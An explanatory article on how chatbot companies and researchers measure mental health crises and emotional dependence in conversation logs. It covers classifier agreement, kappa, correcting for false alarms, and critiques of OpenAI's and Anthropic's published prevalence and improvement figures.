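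Correct matches also add up across the messages in a conversation. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 9.8% of users' messages contained a sign of overreliance, but 63% of conversations contained at least one.

Phang and colleagues tested a correction. The corrected score is the probability that $K$ messages drawn at random from a conversation would include at least one match. If $m$ of the $N$ messages match, and $N$ is at least $K$, the score is

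$$1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

With $K = 10$, a conversation with one match in 100 messages scores 0.1 instead of 1. In the randomised trial, the correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's but left the general pattern similar. Phang and colleagues used the uncorrected scores for their main results. The correction suits frequent, minor cues such as pet names but would be a bad choice for suicidal statements, because a user who writes once in 100 messages that they want to die should not score 0.1.

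For ChatGPT's production logs, OpenAI had the model judge each whole conversation in a single query. The formula for accumulating errors doesn't apply directly to this variant, but a longer conversation still gives the model more text in which to find a match. The paper does not report how often the two methods gave the same answer.

A second version, EmoClassifiersV2, has 53 classifiers and no first stage, so it would be more likely to find the retired man's remark. Each classifier has written criteria that clarify its question, and researchers can also run reworded versions of the question to make the labels more precise. Running so many classifiers on every conversation takes far more computing, and OpenAI used this version only on the trial's 31,857 conversations.

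### Agreement by chance

OpenAI checked the first version of its classifiers against a small set of internal examples and used a separate validation set for each classifier in the second version, but the paper reports no accuracy figures for either. It does compare the first version's labels with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with labels such as affection and seeking support.

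This suggests that the labels reflect real differences between groups of users. But seeing ChatGPT as a friend is closer to companionship than to reliance, and a correlation across users cannot show how often a classifier mislabels a conversation.

Anthropic compared Claude's labels with human judgments. Three raters labelled 11 conversations and resolved their disagreements, then independently labelled a total of 100. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, for example by submitting feedback. Claude's labels matched the raters' in 84.3% of cases for the type of affective conversation, 93.9% for content creation and 89.8% for pushback. In its pilot studies, Anthropic had treated agreement above 80% as satisfactory.

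Raw agreement can be high even when nobody is exercising any judgment. Suppose two raters ignore the conversations and each say "yes" at random 5% of the time. Both will say yes in 0.25% of cases and no in 90.25%, so they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

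A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The 89.8% agreement is hard to interpret because Anthropic reports neither kappa nor the number of validation conversations that contained pushback. If Claude and the raters each found pushback in half of the conversations, kappa would be about 0.80. If each found it in 10%, kappa would be 0.43, and if each found it in 5%, agreement would be slightly worse than chance. The lower values are plausible because, for most kinds of affective conversation in the main study, fewer than 10% of conversations contained pushback. But people may be especially likely to send feedback when Claude has refused them something, so pushback could have been more common in the validation set.

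The 84.3% combines all the affective categories, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations. A classifier that never used those labels would be right about them more than 99.5% of the time, and a random sample of 100 conversations would probably include no examples of either.

Kappa is also unreliable when a label is very rare, because one or two conversations can largely determine the result. Suppose two raters each flag two conversations out of 100. Kappa is 1 if they flag the same two, 0.49 if they have one in common and −0.02 if they have none, although raw agreement is at least 96% in every case. For this reason, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), a study of conversations between people and an AI system, excluded rare labels and reported an average kappa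 of 0.62 for the other eight.

Researchers can reduce the problem by including more positive cases. In their study of delusional conversations, Moore and colleagues checked each of their 28 labels on ten messages the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. They also read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. Reading the flagged messages measured the model's precision on those logs, but not how many such messages it had missed.

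### Tests against clinicians

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's responses were desirable. This figure does not measure the accuracy of its crisis detection, and OpenAI's post gives no agreement figure for whether a user was suicidal, psychotic or emotionally reliant. If half of the responses had been desirable, 71% to 77% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

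Other tests involving clinicians also assess the chatbot's behaviour. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and artificial users, some of them suicidal. Three clinicians rated how safely the chatbot behaved in each, and a language model did the same using their rubric. The model's ratings agreed closely with the clinicians' consensus, but the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the artificial users were. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies a similar method to psychosis, with questions such as whether a response validates the user's delusion. A model could do well on either test and still be poor at finding the few people in crisis among millions of ordinary users.

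In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and had a language model check each one four times for suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 real cases. The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations the model flagged, so even if all 456 were real cases, it found at most about 85% of the real cases in that group. Ash itself had provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases the classifier missed.

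Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the model's labels, and found six with signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The model had flagged all six, along with five others. With so few cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes Ash, but the company did test its classifier on real users and publish the misses.

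Simulated test messages can make detection look easier than it is. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by their employer, Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages. The filter detected 99% of the crisis messages and left 99% of the others unflagged. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly, and the non-crisis messages were about matters such as appointments and insurance. Messages expressing ordinary grief would be a harder test.

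OpenAI's public moderation model detected only 42% of the same crisis messages and flagged almost none of the other messages. Part of the gap arises because the test included categories, such as neglect, that the model was not designed to cover. It detected 88% of messages about suicide and self-harm in another dataset. These results for the public model do not show how well OpenAI's internal crisis classifiers work.

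Nguyen and colleagues tested how well three open models detected dependence by comparing their labels with the consensus of trained annotators, who were researchers in computing and communication, not clinicians. They counted a detector as satisfactory if it scored well on F1, which combines precision and recall. At least one detector was satisfactory for 12 of the 14 signs of overreliance. The models were very good at recognising claims that the AI met needs nobody else could meet.

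But no version detected any of the statements that the user had no need to talk to others, or the one case of a user compulsively returning to the chatbot. These were the two rarest signs in the data and among the closest to OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance. The test sets were also artificially enriched to one positive case for every four negatives, so a larger share of the detectors' alarms would be false on ordinary traffic.

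*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) tested labels for messages from vulnerable users of companion apps and for the chatbots' replies. The table compares the results with those of the other studies, using kappa or similar measures that correct for chance.

| Study | Label | People with one another | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 28 features of delusional chats | 0.61 | 0.57 |
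| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | Type of message or reply | 0.66 | 0.70 and 0.59 (two raters) |
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety of the chatbot's behaviour | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 14 signs of overreliance | 0.73 (median) | Not reported on this scale |
| Nelson and colleagues | Crisis or no crisis, simulated messages | 0.99 | Not reported on this scale |

In studies that tested both, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is a good reason to use models for labelling, but a better model cannot fully resolve disagreement among people. If careful readers disagree about whether a message shows dependence, the rate of dependence a company reports will partly reflect whose interpretation its labelling prompt follows. Raters agreed almost perfectly only on Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages, most of which were explicit.

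### Slang, fiction and other languages

People in danger often avoid plain words. Nelson and colleagues included some slang in their test, such as "unalive" for suicide. A company can add known terms like this to a prompt, but it cannot do so for a private code. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who explained a system in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not flag these messages. A person who remembered the explanation would have understood them. Moore and colleagues gave their model only the three preceding messages as context, so it would probably have missed their meaning too.

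Fiction causes the opposite error, because a classifier can mistake a character's despair for the user's. The problem could be large, since *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed 34% of 573,000 English-language chatbot conversations as requests for fiction, broadly defined. If the user wants help writing a story, the EmoClassifiers prompt tells the model to disregard the story itself. This prevents many false alarms, but the model may then miss a user who describes their own suicidal thoughts through a character.

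Roleplay is harder still, because the user speaks as the character. Moore and colleagues revised their prompts many times to separate roleplay from sincere statements, but they still list cases where the two were confused. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts by hand because they contained only roleplay. A company that doesn't let people read its logs has to use a model to identify roleplay.

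Most of these tests also cover only English. Phang and colleagues ran EmoClassifiers only on English conversations, Moore and colleagues excluded logs in other languages, and Nelson and colleagues wrote all their messages in English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) suggests that translating calls into English could preserve a model's accuracy. But some of the models in that study labelled every call as at risk, so they had perfect recall but only 52% accuracy. Helpline callers have also already decided to ask for help, unlike most people who mention suicide to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimates of crisis and emotional reliance cover ChatGPT users in general, but its post gives no accuracy figures for any language.

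## Prevalence of rare conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of the people using ChatGPT in a given week show signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional reliance. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

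| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that "millions" of people a week show emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, which is true only if few people show both. The yearly number also can't be determined from the weekly figures. The same 1.2 million people might show signs of suicidal planning every week, or it might be a completely different 1.2 million each time, which would total 62 million over a year.

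Most people with possible signs of psychosis or mania probably send very few messages that show those signs. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion user messages a day, 0.01% of messages is about 1.8 million a week, or roughly three for each of these people. The average user sends about 23 messages a week in all. If a single flagged message is enough to count someone, one classifier error can add a person to the total.

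### Newer figures

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new rates. At the old rates, 630,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and each of the other groups would include 1.35 million people, but there is no evidence that the rates stayed the same. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October 2026. The figures in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) are about time spent. For example, fewer than 2% of teens use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row.

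In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm on Claude.ai and shows the user a banner with helplines, but did not report how often the banner appears. That count would overstate the number of people in danger because the classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

The best newer measurement comes from Ash, the mental health chatbot. In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians found six cases of suicide risk or self-harm among 600 random conversations, or 1.0%, with a plausible range of about 0.4% to 2.2%. This is a share of conversations, not of weekly users, and it includes self-harm without suicidal intent. People go to Ash for help with their mental health, so a higher rate than ChatGPT's is unsurprising.

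The Ash study also shows how much a rate can depend on one setting, in this case how many of the language model's four checks must flag a conversation. Of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the model flagged 5.8% in at least one check but only 2.6% in three or four. The researchers adopted the stricter rule for the next batch because the looser one produced more false alarms than their clinicians could review.

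### How false alarms swamp a rare condition

If 1,500 of a million weekly users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning, a classifier with 90% recall will find 1,350 of them. Its specificity determines how many of the other 998,500 it flags by mistake.

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 0.14% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 0.23% | 57% |
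| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 1.13% | 12% |

A specificity of 99% sounds excellent, yet here it makes the condition look more than seven times as common as it is. Precision also changes from one population to another, even if the classifier doesn't. The model that Stamatis and colleagues tested on Ash had a specificity of 99.2%, and 55% of the conversations it flagged were real cases. With the same specificity and perfect recall in a population where only 0.15% are real cases, its precision would be about 15%. (It might do better than that on ChatGPT, where a conversation about spreadsheets is easy to clear.)

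If 0.15% is the share of users that OpenAI's classifiers flagged, they wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of users, so their specificity must be at least 99.85%. For the 0.01% of messages, it must be at least 99.99%. But classifiers at exactly these minimums would produce the published rates even if there were no real cases. In its post, OpenAI gives neither the error rates nor any indication of whether it corrected for them.

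Missed cases have the opposite effect, making the measured rate too low. With no false alarms and a recall of 50%, a measured rate of 0.15% would mean a true rate of 0.30%, or 2.4 million people. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, examined a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and the study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about how common the defects are.

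### Correcting a measured rate

If a company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Let $p$ be the measured rate, $\pi$ the true prevalence, $Se$ the recall (sensitivity) and $Sp$ the specificity. The measured rate is the sum of the true cases caught and the false alarms:

$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which the two epidemiologists it is named after published in 1978:

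$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the middle row of the table, with an unrounded measured rate of 0.235%, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.00235 + 0.999 - 1}{0.9 + 0.999 - 1} \approx 0.0015$$

which is the true 0.15%.

The correction breaks down when the classifier is hardly better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero. For a rare condition, the numerator causes trouble much sooner. It is the measured rate minus the false-alarm rate, and when those two are close, a tiny error in either changes the estimate a lot. If the measured rate stays at 0.235% but the specificity is really 99.8%, the corrected prevalence falls from 0.15% to 0.04%, or from 1.2 million ChatGPT users to about 310,000. At 99.7%, the estimate is negative, so that specificity cannot be right. Recall matters far less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 0.15% to 0.17%.

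In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had tried the test on only 32 women without HIV and got one false positive. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. If that one woman had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%.

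A 2020 study of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, ran into the same problem. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, and the test's false-positive rate appeared to be about 0.5%. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for uncertainty about the false-positive rate, the distribution of likely prevalences had a second peak at zero. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that the test results alone could not rule out a prevalence of 0%, though a county of about two million people surely had some infections. Some ChatGPT users are surely suicidal too, but knowing that doesn't help determine whether the number is 300,000 or 1.2 million.

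### What a small validation set leaves open

Suppose people find no signs of suicidal planning in 100 conversations, and the classifier clears all of them. If its false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{100}$, which stays above 5% until $f$ reaches about 3%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3%, twenty times the 0.15% prevalence OpenAI reported. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after $n$ trials without an error is about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 0.15% requires 2,000 negatives without a false alarm, and lowering it to 0.015% requires 20,000.

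Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen correction to language models that grade text. They recommend labelling a small pilot set by hand, then using the remaining labelling effort on whichever type of example most reduces the uncertainty. In one illustration with a measured rate of 30%, about 200 labelled examples narrow the uncertainty to a band 10 percentage points wide, which is useful for a true rate near 30% but far too wide for one near 0.15%.

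For a rare condition, the variance formula shows that almost all the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the specificity, so nearly all the labelling should go to conversations without the condition. A hundred true cases would be plenty for estimating recall. Even with this allocation, a precise estimate requires a lot of labelling. If a company checked 10,000 negatives and found 10 false positives, a corrected estimate of 0.15% would still have a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.22%, or 640,000 to 1.8 million people out of 800 million.

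### Reading more of the flagged conversations

Finding those hundred true cases by random sampling would mean reading the chats of about 67,000 people. Researchers can avoid this by sampling flagged conversations much more heavily than the rest, then weighting each case they find by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the imbalance.

Among the million users above, the classifier with 99.9% specificity flags 2,349 people. If reviewers check one in five of them, or about 470 people, they will find about 270 true cases. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 1,350 true cases among everyone flagged. A random sample of 470 people from the full million would probably contain one true case or none.

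The weights make the estimate unstable for users the classifier cleared. About 150 of these 997,651 users are true cases. If reviewers check 5,000 of the cleared users, each one represents about 200, and the reviewers will most likely find one case or none. Finding one would add about 200 people to the estimated total. Even if they find none, there could still be as many as 600 missed cases.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by also oversampling near misses, conversations the classifier almost flagged, on the assumption that most missed cases are there. Stamatis and colleagues took a similar approach with the 318 September conversations that their model had flagged only once or twice in four runs. They confirmed no case in that group of a person at risk going without crisis resources. The assumption fails for someone who writes in a private code, because the classifier may give their conversations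 a very low risk score.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, mostly on borderline cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which concerns faults in industrial machinery, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to its reviewers. It assumes they raise false alarms on 5% to 10% of clear-cut recordings and on 15% to 30% in a group with many difficult ones. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the false-alarm rate was 58%. Reviewers of ambiguous remarks about death could plausibly have a similar problem, and a company that used one error rate for all its conversations would get the correction wrong for both easy and hard ones.

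Privacy is again the main obstacle for companies, because someone would have to read thousands of conversations that the classifier labeled harmless. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share data for research, and they acknowledge that these people may differ from other users in distress or trust. A correction based on these volunteers could therefore be wrong for other users.

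### The reported 65% to 80% improvement

OpenAI also reported, with its prevalence estimates, that ChatGPT now gave far fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in these conversations. It compared the 3 October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the 15 August version in live traffic, and gave results from two sets of tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August and October |
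|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

OpenAI reported the drop in poor responses in live traffic as a relative reduction and did not publish the starting rates. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with a bad answer. The calculation also excludes poor responses in conversations that the classifiers failed to detect.

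OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good response and used them both to train the model and to judge the result. A model trained towards a set of criteria ought to do better on them. The improvement can still be real, since a company has to train its model towards something, but any mistake in the criteria would affect both the training and the measurement, so it would not show up in the score.

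The automated test scores also exaggerate the change because of how the tests were built. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company chose cases that its existing models handled badly and used language models to grade the answers. If two equally good models each failed on a different, random 10% of prompts, the first would score 0% on a test made up only of its own failures, while the second would score about 90%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News nevertheless reported, based on the 91% score, that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time.

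A grader's error rates can also differ between two models. Suppose both versions give a bad response 5% of the time, but the grader catches 90% of the old version's bad responses and only 30% of the new version's, because the new ones always include a helpline number. The measured rate would fall by two thirds, from 4.5% to 1.5%, even though the true rate had not changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind when language models graded answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, one grader scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates can make the worse model look better. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model, but OpenAI's publications on the October update report no such check.

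The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence that the improvement was real, because people made the judgments and found fewer undesired responses in all three areas. But the clinicians found smaller reductions, even though they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% fall would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. They were rating unusually hard conversations, so both figures may be right, but then the larger one is weak evidence about the conversations in which a bad answer would be most dangerous.

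Later outside tests also suggest improvement. Digital Trends mentions one by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and another by the nonprofit lab Transluce, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. It is reasonable to conclude that ChatGPT's responses improved, and to treat the 65% and 80% figures as measurements on OpenAI's own scale.

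### Compared with what?

OpenAI presented the prevalence figures as an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It also warned that small differences in measurement could have a large effect and that later figures might not be comparable.

In a New York Times essay quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, called the release a "great first step" but criticised it for coming "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Altman had recently said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults, to which Adler replied, "Prove it." In the version of the essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler asked for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that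 YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

In a broader critique published by Georgetown Law (2025), three former US government officials pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why it measured these conditions and left out others, such as substance abuse, and had not described its method in detail or promised updates. They also questioned its clinicians' independence. In June 2026, Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, still blamed the companies' secrecy for the lack of public knowledge.

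OpenAI's warning about comparability is fair, but it doesn't justify publishing no trend. When a company changes its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same month of conversations and publish both results. Readers could then separate a change in users from a change in measurement.

OpenAI's post also does not compare its figures with rates in the general population. It notes that distress exists in every society and that a growing user base will include some people in distress. This suggests that the figures may only reflect how many people use ChatGPT, which could be true but cannot be checked from the post.

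Finding a suitable rate for comparison would be difficult. Surveys usually ask whether someone has planned suicide in the past year, while OpenAI counts people who show signs of planning it in one week. Suppose that 1% of people make such plans in a year. If each episode falls within two calendar weeks, about 0.04% of people will be affected in a given week, and if it spans eight, about 0.15%. Survey respondents also answer a direct question, whereas ChatGPT users have to raise the subject themselves. If only one in five affected users did so, a rate of 0.15% in the logs would correspond to 0.75% of users. Researchers would also have to match age and country.

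Even a well-matched comparison could not show whether ChatGPT contributes to these conditions. People in distress may seek out a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour, which would raise the rate among users even if the chatbot helped them. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has no comparable rate in the general population, because people who have never used ChatGPT cannot be attached to it.

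## Dependence as a property of a person

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, based on what people write in a single week. Dependence usually takes more than a week to develop, and one conversation can contain at most a sign of it.

Phang and colleagues measured problematic use of ChatGPT with a questionnaire about preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and changes in mood. People have withdrawal symptoms only while they are away from the chatbot, and they discover a loss of control when they try to cut down and fail. If the nurse in Leeds stays in one evening to chat with Claude, the nurse may just be tired. If this happens most evenings for six months, the nurse may be dependent, even though each chat looks much like the first.

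A classifier could detect the whole pattern in one message, such as "I talk to you every night and I've stopped seeing anyone else". But many people may never write such a message, because the habit can grow too slowly for them to notice. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often start with ordinary tasks, then share something personal, find the reply rewarding and come back for more, much as colleagues become friends.

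*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), which analysed Reddit posts, describes a user who relied on one AI companion for more than a year and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it. An update then made the chatbot more distant. The user felt rejected and grieved, then stopped using it. A company that had sampled one conversation from before the update would probably have found a friendly chat, and the user's departure would have looked like any other account becoming inactive.

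Psychologists disagree about whether "dependence" is the right word. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' scores on existing dependence scales did not line up well with whether they considered themselves dependent. It suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their use changes over time may be better indicators than session length. A company can measure session length from one conversation, but it has to link conversations to measure frequency or change.

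### From conversations to people

Very different groups of people could produce Anthropic's figure of 2.9% affective conversations. Suppose every user has 20 conversations, and each conversation has a 2.9% chance of being affective, whoever the user is. The share of users with at least one affective conversation is then

$$1-(1-0.029)^{20}\approx 0.44$$

or 44%. If the same number of affective conversations all came from users who talk about nothing else, only about 3% of users would have any.

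| Who has the affective conversations | Users with at least one | Users with at least half affective |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at random | 44% | almost none |
| 1% of users talk of nothing else, the rest at random | 33% | 1% |
| Only users who talk of nothing else | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The last column, the share of users with at least half of their conversations affective, matters most for a study of dependence. The 2.9% figure is consistent with any share from zero to 5.8%. Even users in this group might not be dependent, since someone could use Claude only for career coaching and have an otherwise full life.

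### What 1.15 conversations per user can hide

Anthropic's figure of at most 1.15 affective conversations per user covers only the conversations in its 2025 sample, so the average can be close to 1 even if some users have hundreds in total.

Suppose 99,000 people have two affective conversations each during the sampling period, and another 1,000 people have 200 each. The heavy users are 1% of the group but account for about half of the conversations. A company that samples 0.3% of the conversations at random will draw about 1,194 conversations from about 1,045 people, an average of 1.14 per person. Most of the heavy users will appear once or not at all.

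Anthropic doesn't report what share of Claude's traffic it sampled. If the share was 0.3%, the sample of 4.46 million conversations would imply about 1.5 billion conversations in 13 days. That seems too many for Claude in April 2025, so the true rate was probably higher. A higher rate makes the average of 1.15 conversations per person more informative. But suppose the rate was 10%, 100,000 people had one affective conversation each and 80 people had 200 each. The sample would contain about 11,600 conversations from 10,080 people, which is also 1.15 per person. The 80 heavy users would be 0.08% of all 100,080 people and have 14% of the conversations. Anthropic's figure is good evidence that a handful of users did not produce most of the sample, but it doesn't rule out a group of heavy users about as rare as the ones in OpenAI's estimates.

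Two hundred conversations in 13 days is also extreme. Someone who started one conversation with Claude every night would have only 13, and a 10% sample would include 1.3 of them on average, so this person would hardly stand out.

In the public WildChat dataset, a low average hides some heavy users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports an average of 1.8 conversations per user, and nearly 95% of the 2.6 million users have only one. Yet 837 users have at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 418 conversations each. If the rest are similar, 0.03% of WildChat's users produced about 7% of its conversations.

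Counting conversations can also miss people who keep returning to the same one. Someone who added to a single chat every night for a month would count as having one conversation. In the ChatGPT histories that users donated for *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the average conversation had six turns but lasted 16.6 hours, which suggests that people often reopen old chats.

Anthropic kept only one conversation per user in its 2026 study of personal guidance, and so removed roughly 361,000 repeat visits from the sample. Those visits would have been some of the most useful material for studying dependence.

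Anthropic acknowledges in its 2025 post that it had no data over time and did not analyse individual users, which made emotional dependency difficult to study. Anthropic also leaves open how "power users", who may see Claude more as a companion than an assistant, turn to it for emotional support.

### OpenAI's heavy voice users

Phang and colleagues could study individual people because they linked the labels on conversations to accounts. Starting in late 2024, they counted each user's daily messages in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 on any day joined a group of power users and stayed in it for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

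Across more than 3 million conversations, the power users tended to trigger all the emotional classifiers more often than the comparison group, and some, such as "Pet Name", more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then narrowed the power users to about 6,000 people who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, and followed them for up to three months.

For each label, the researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that had it, then sorted the users from lowest to highest. For most labels, most users had the label in almost none of their conversations, often fewer than 1%. In the top tenth (about 600 people), the labels appeared regularly, and a few of these people had them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all 6,000 users would have hidden this group.

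This is the best evidence from a company's own logs that emotional use is concentrated in a few people, but it doesn't show how many ChatGPT users are dependent. OpenAI selected the 6,000 users for sending a lot of voice messages, assuming that heavy use correlates with emotional use. This method would include a salesman who rehearses pitches aloud for hours but miss a widow who types ten messages about her loneliness every night. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most labels were also 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues sorted users separately for each label, so their charts don't show whether the same people ranked highest on every label.

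A survey of both groups, with 4,076 responses (1,743 from power users), suggests that heavy use is only a weak sign of attachment. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but most people in both groups reported neither. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many of the heaviest voice users.

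### Rising and falling use

Phang and colleagues also used the linked labels to look for change over time. For each user with at least 14 days of activity, about half of the group, they calculated the daily share of conversations that had a given label, then fitted a straight line through those shares. The slope of the line summarises the trend. If a user's share rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 60 days, the slope is half a percentage point per day.

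Most users' slopes were near zero or negative, and a few were clearly positive. A slope measures only the change in the emotional share of a user's conversations, so a slope near zero doesn't rule out heavy emotional use. Someone who seeks emotional support in 80% of their conversations every day for three months has a slope of zero, the same as someone who never does. The slope is also zero if a user triples their number of conversations while the emotional share stays the same.

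How users were selected probably made some of the slopes more negative. People joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so their use would tend to fall afterwards. If they talk about feelings more when they use ChatGPT more, the labels would become rarer too. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed people only after their use was high, which may bias the results. The study therefore also largely missed the period in which a habit would have formed.

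Chance can produce steep slopes in both directions. If users had one conversation a day for 30 days, and each conversation had a constant 20% chance of being emotional, about one in six users would have a fitted line that rises by roughly 25 percentage points or more over the month. With more than 20 labels and thousands of users, some of the rising trends must be noise, though others may be real.

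Even a real rise can have several explanations. A woman whose mother dies in the third week may start turning to ChatGPT for comfort every night. Another user may do the same because an update made the chatbot warmer. The two slopes could be identical, and OpenAI had no record of the bereavement. To protect privacy, the researchers chose not to link the labels and survey answers to any other account information, so they could not check even the simplest alternative explanations. A randomised trial could separate some of these causes.

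### Longer histories

Since OpenAI's study, researchers have followed people for longer by asking them for their chat histories. The 300 participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* donated histories that averaged 461 conversations over 714 days. More of them came to use ChatGPT as a companion over time, and those conversations grew longer. The study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so it provides little evidence about casual users. The model also changed several times during the period studied, which makes it hard to tell whether these trends reflect a deepening habit or a friendlier chatbot.

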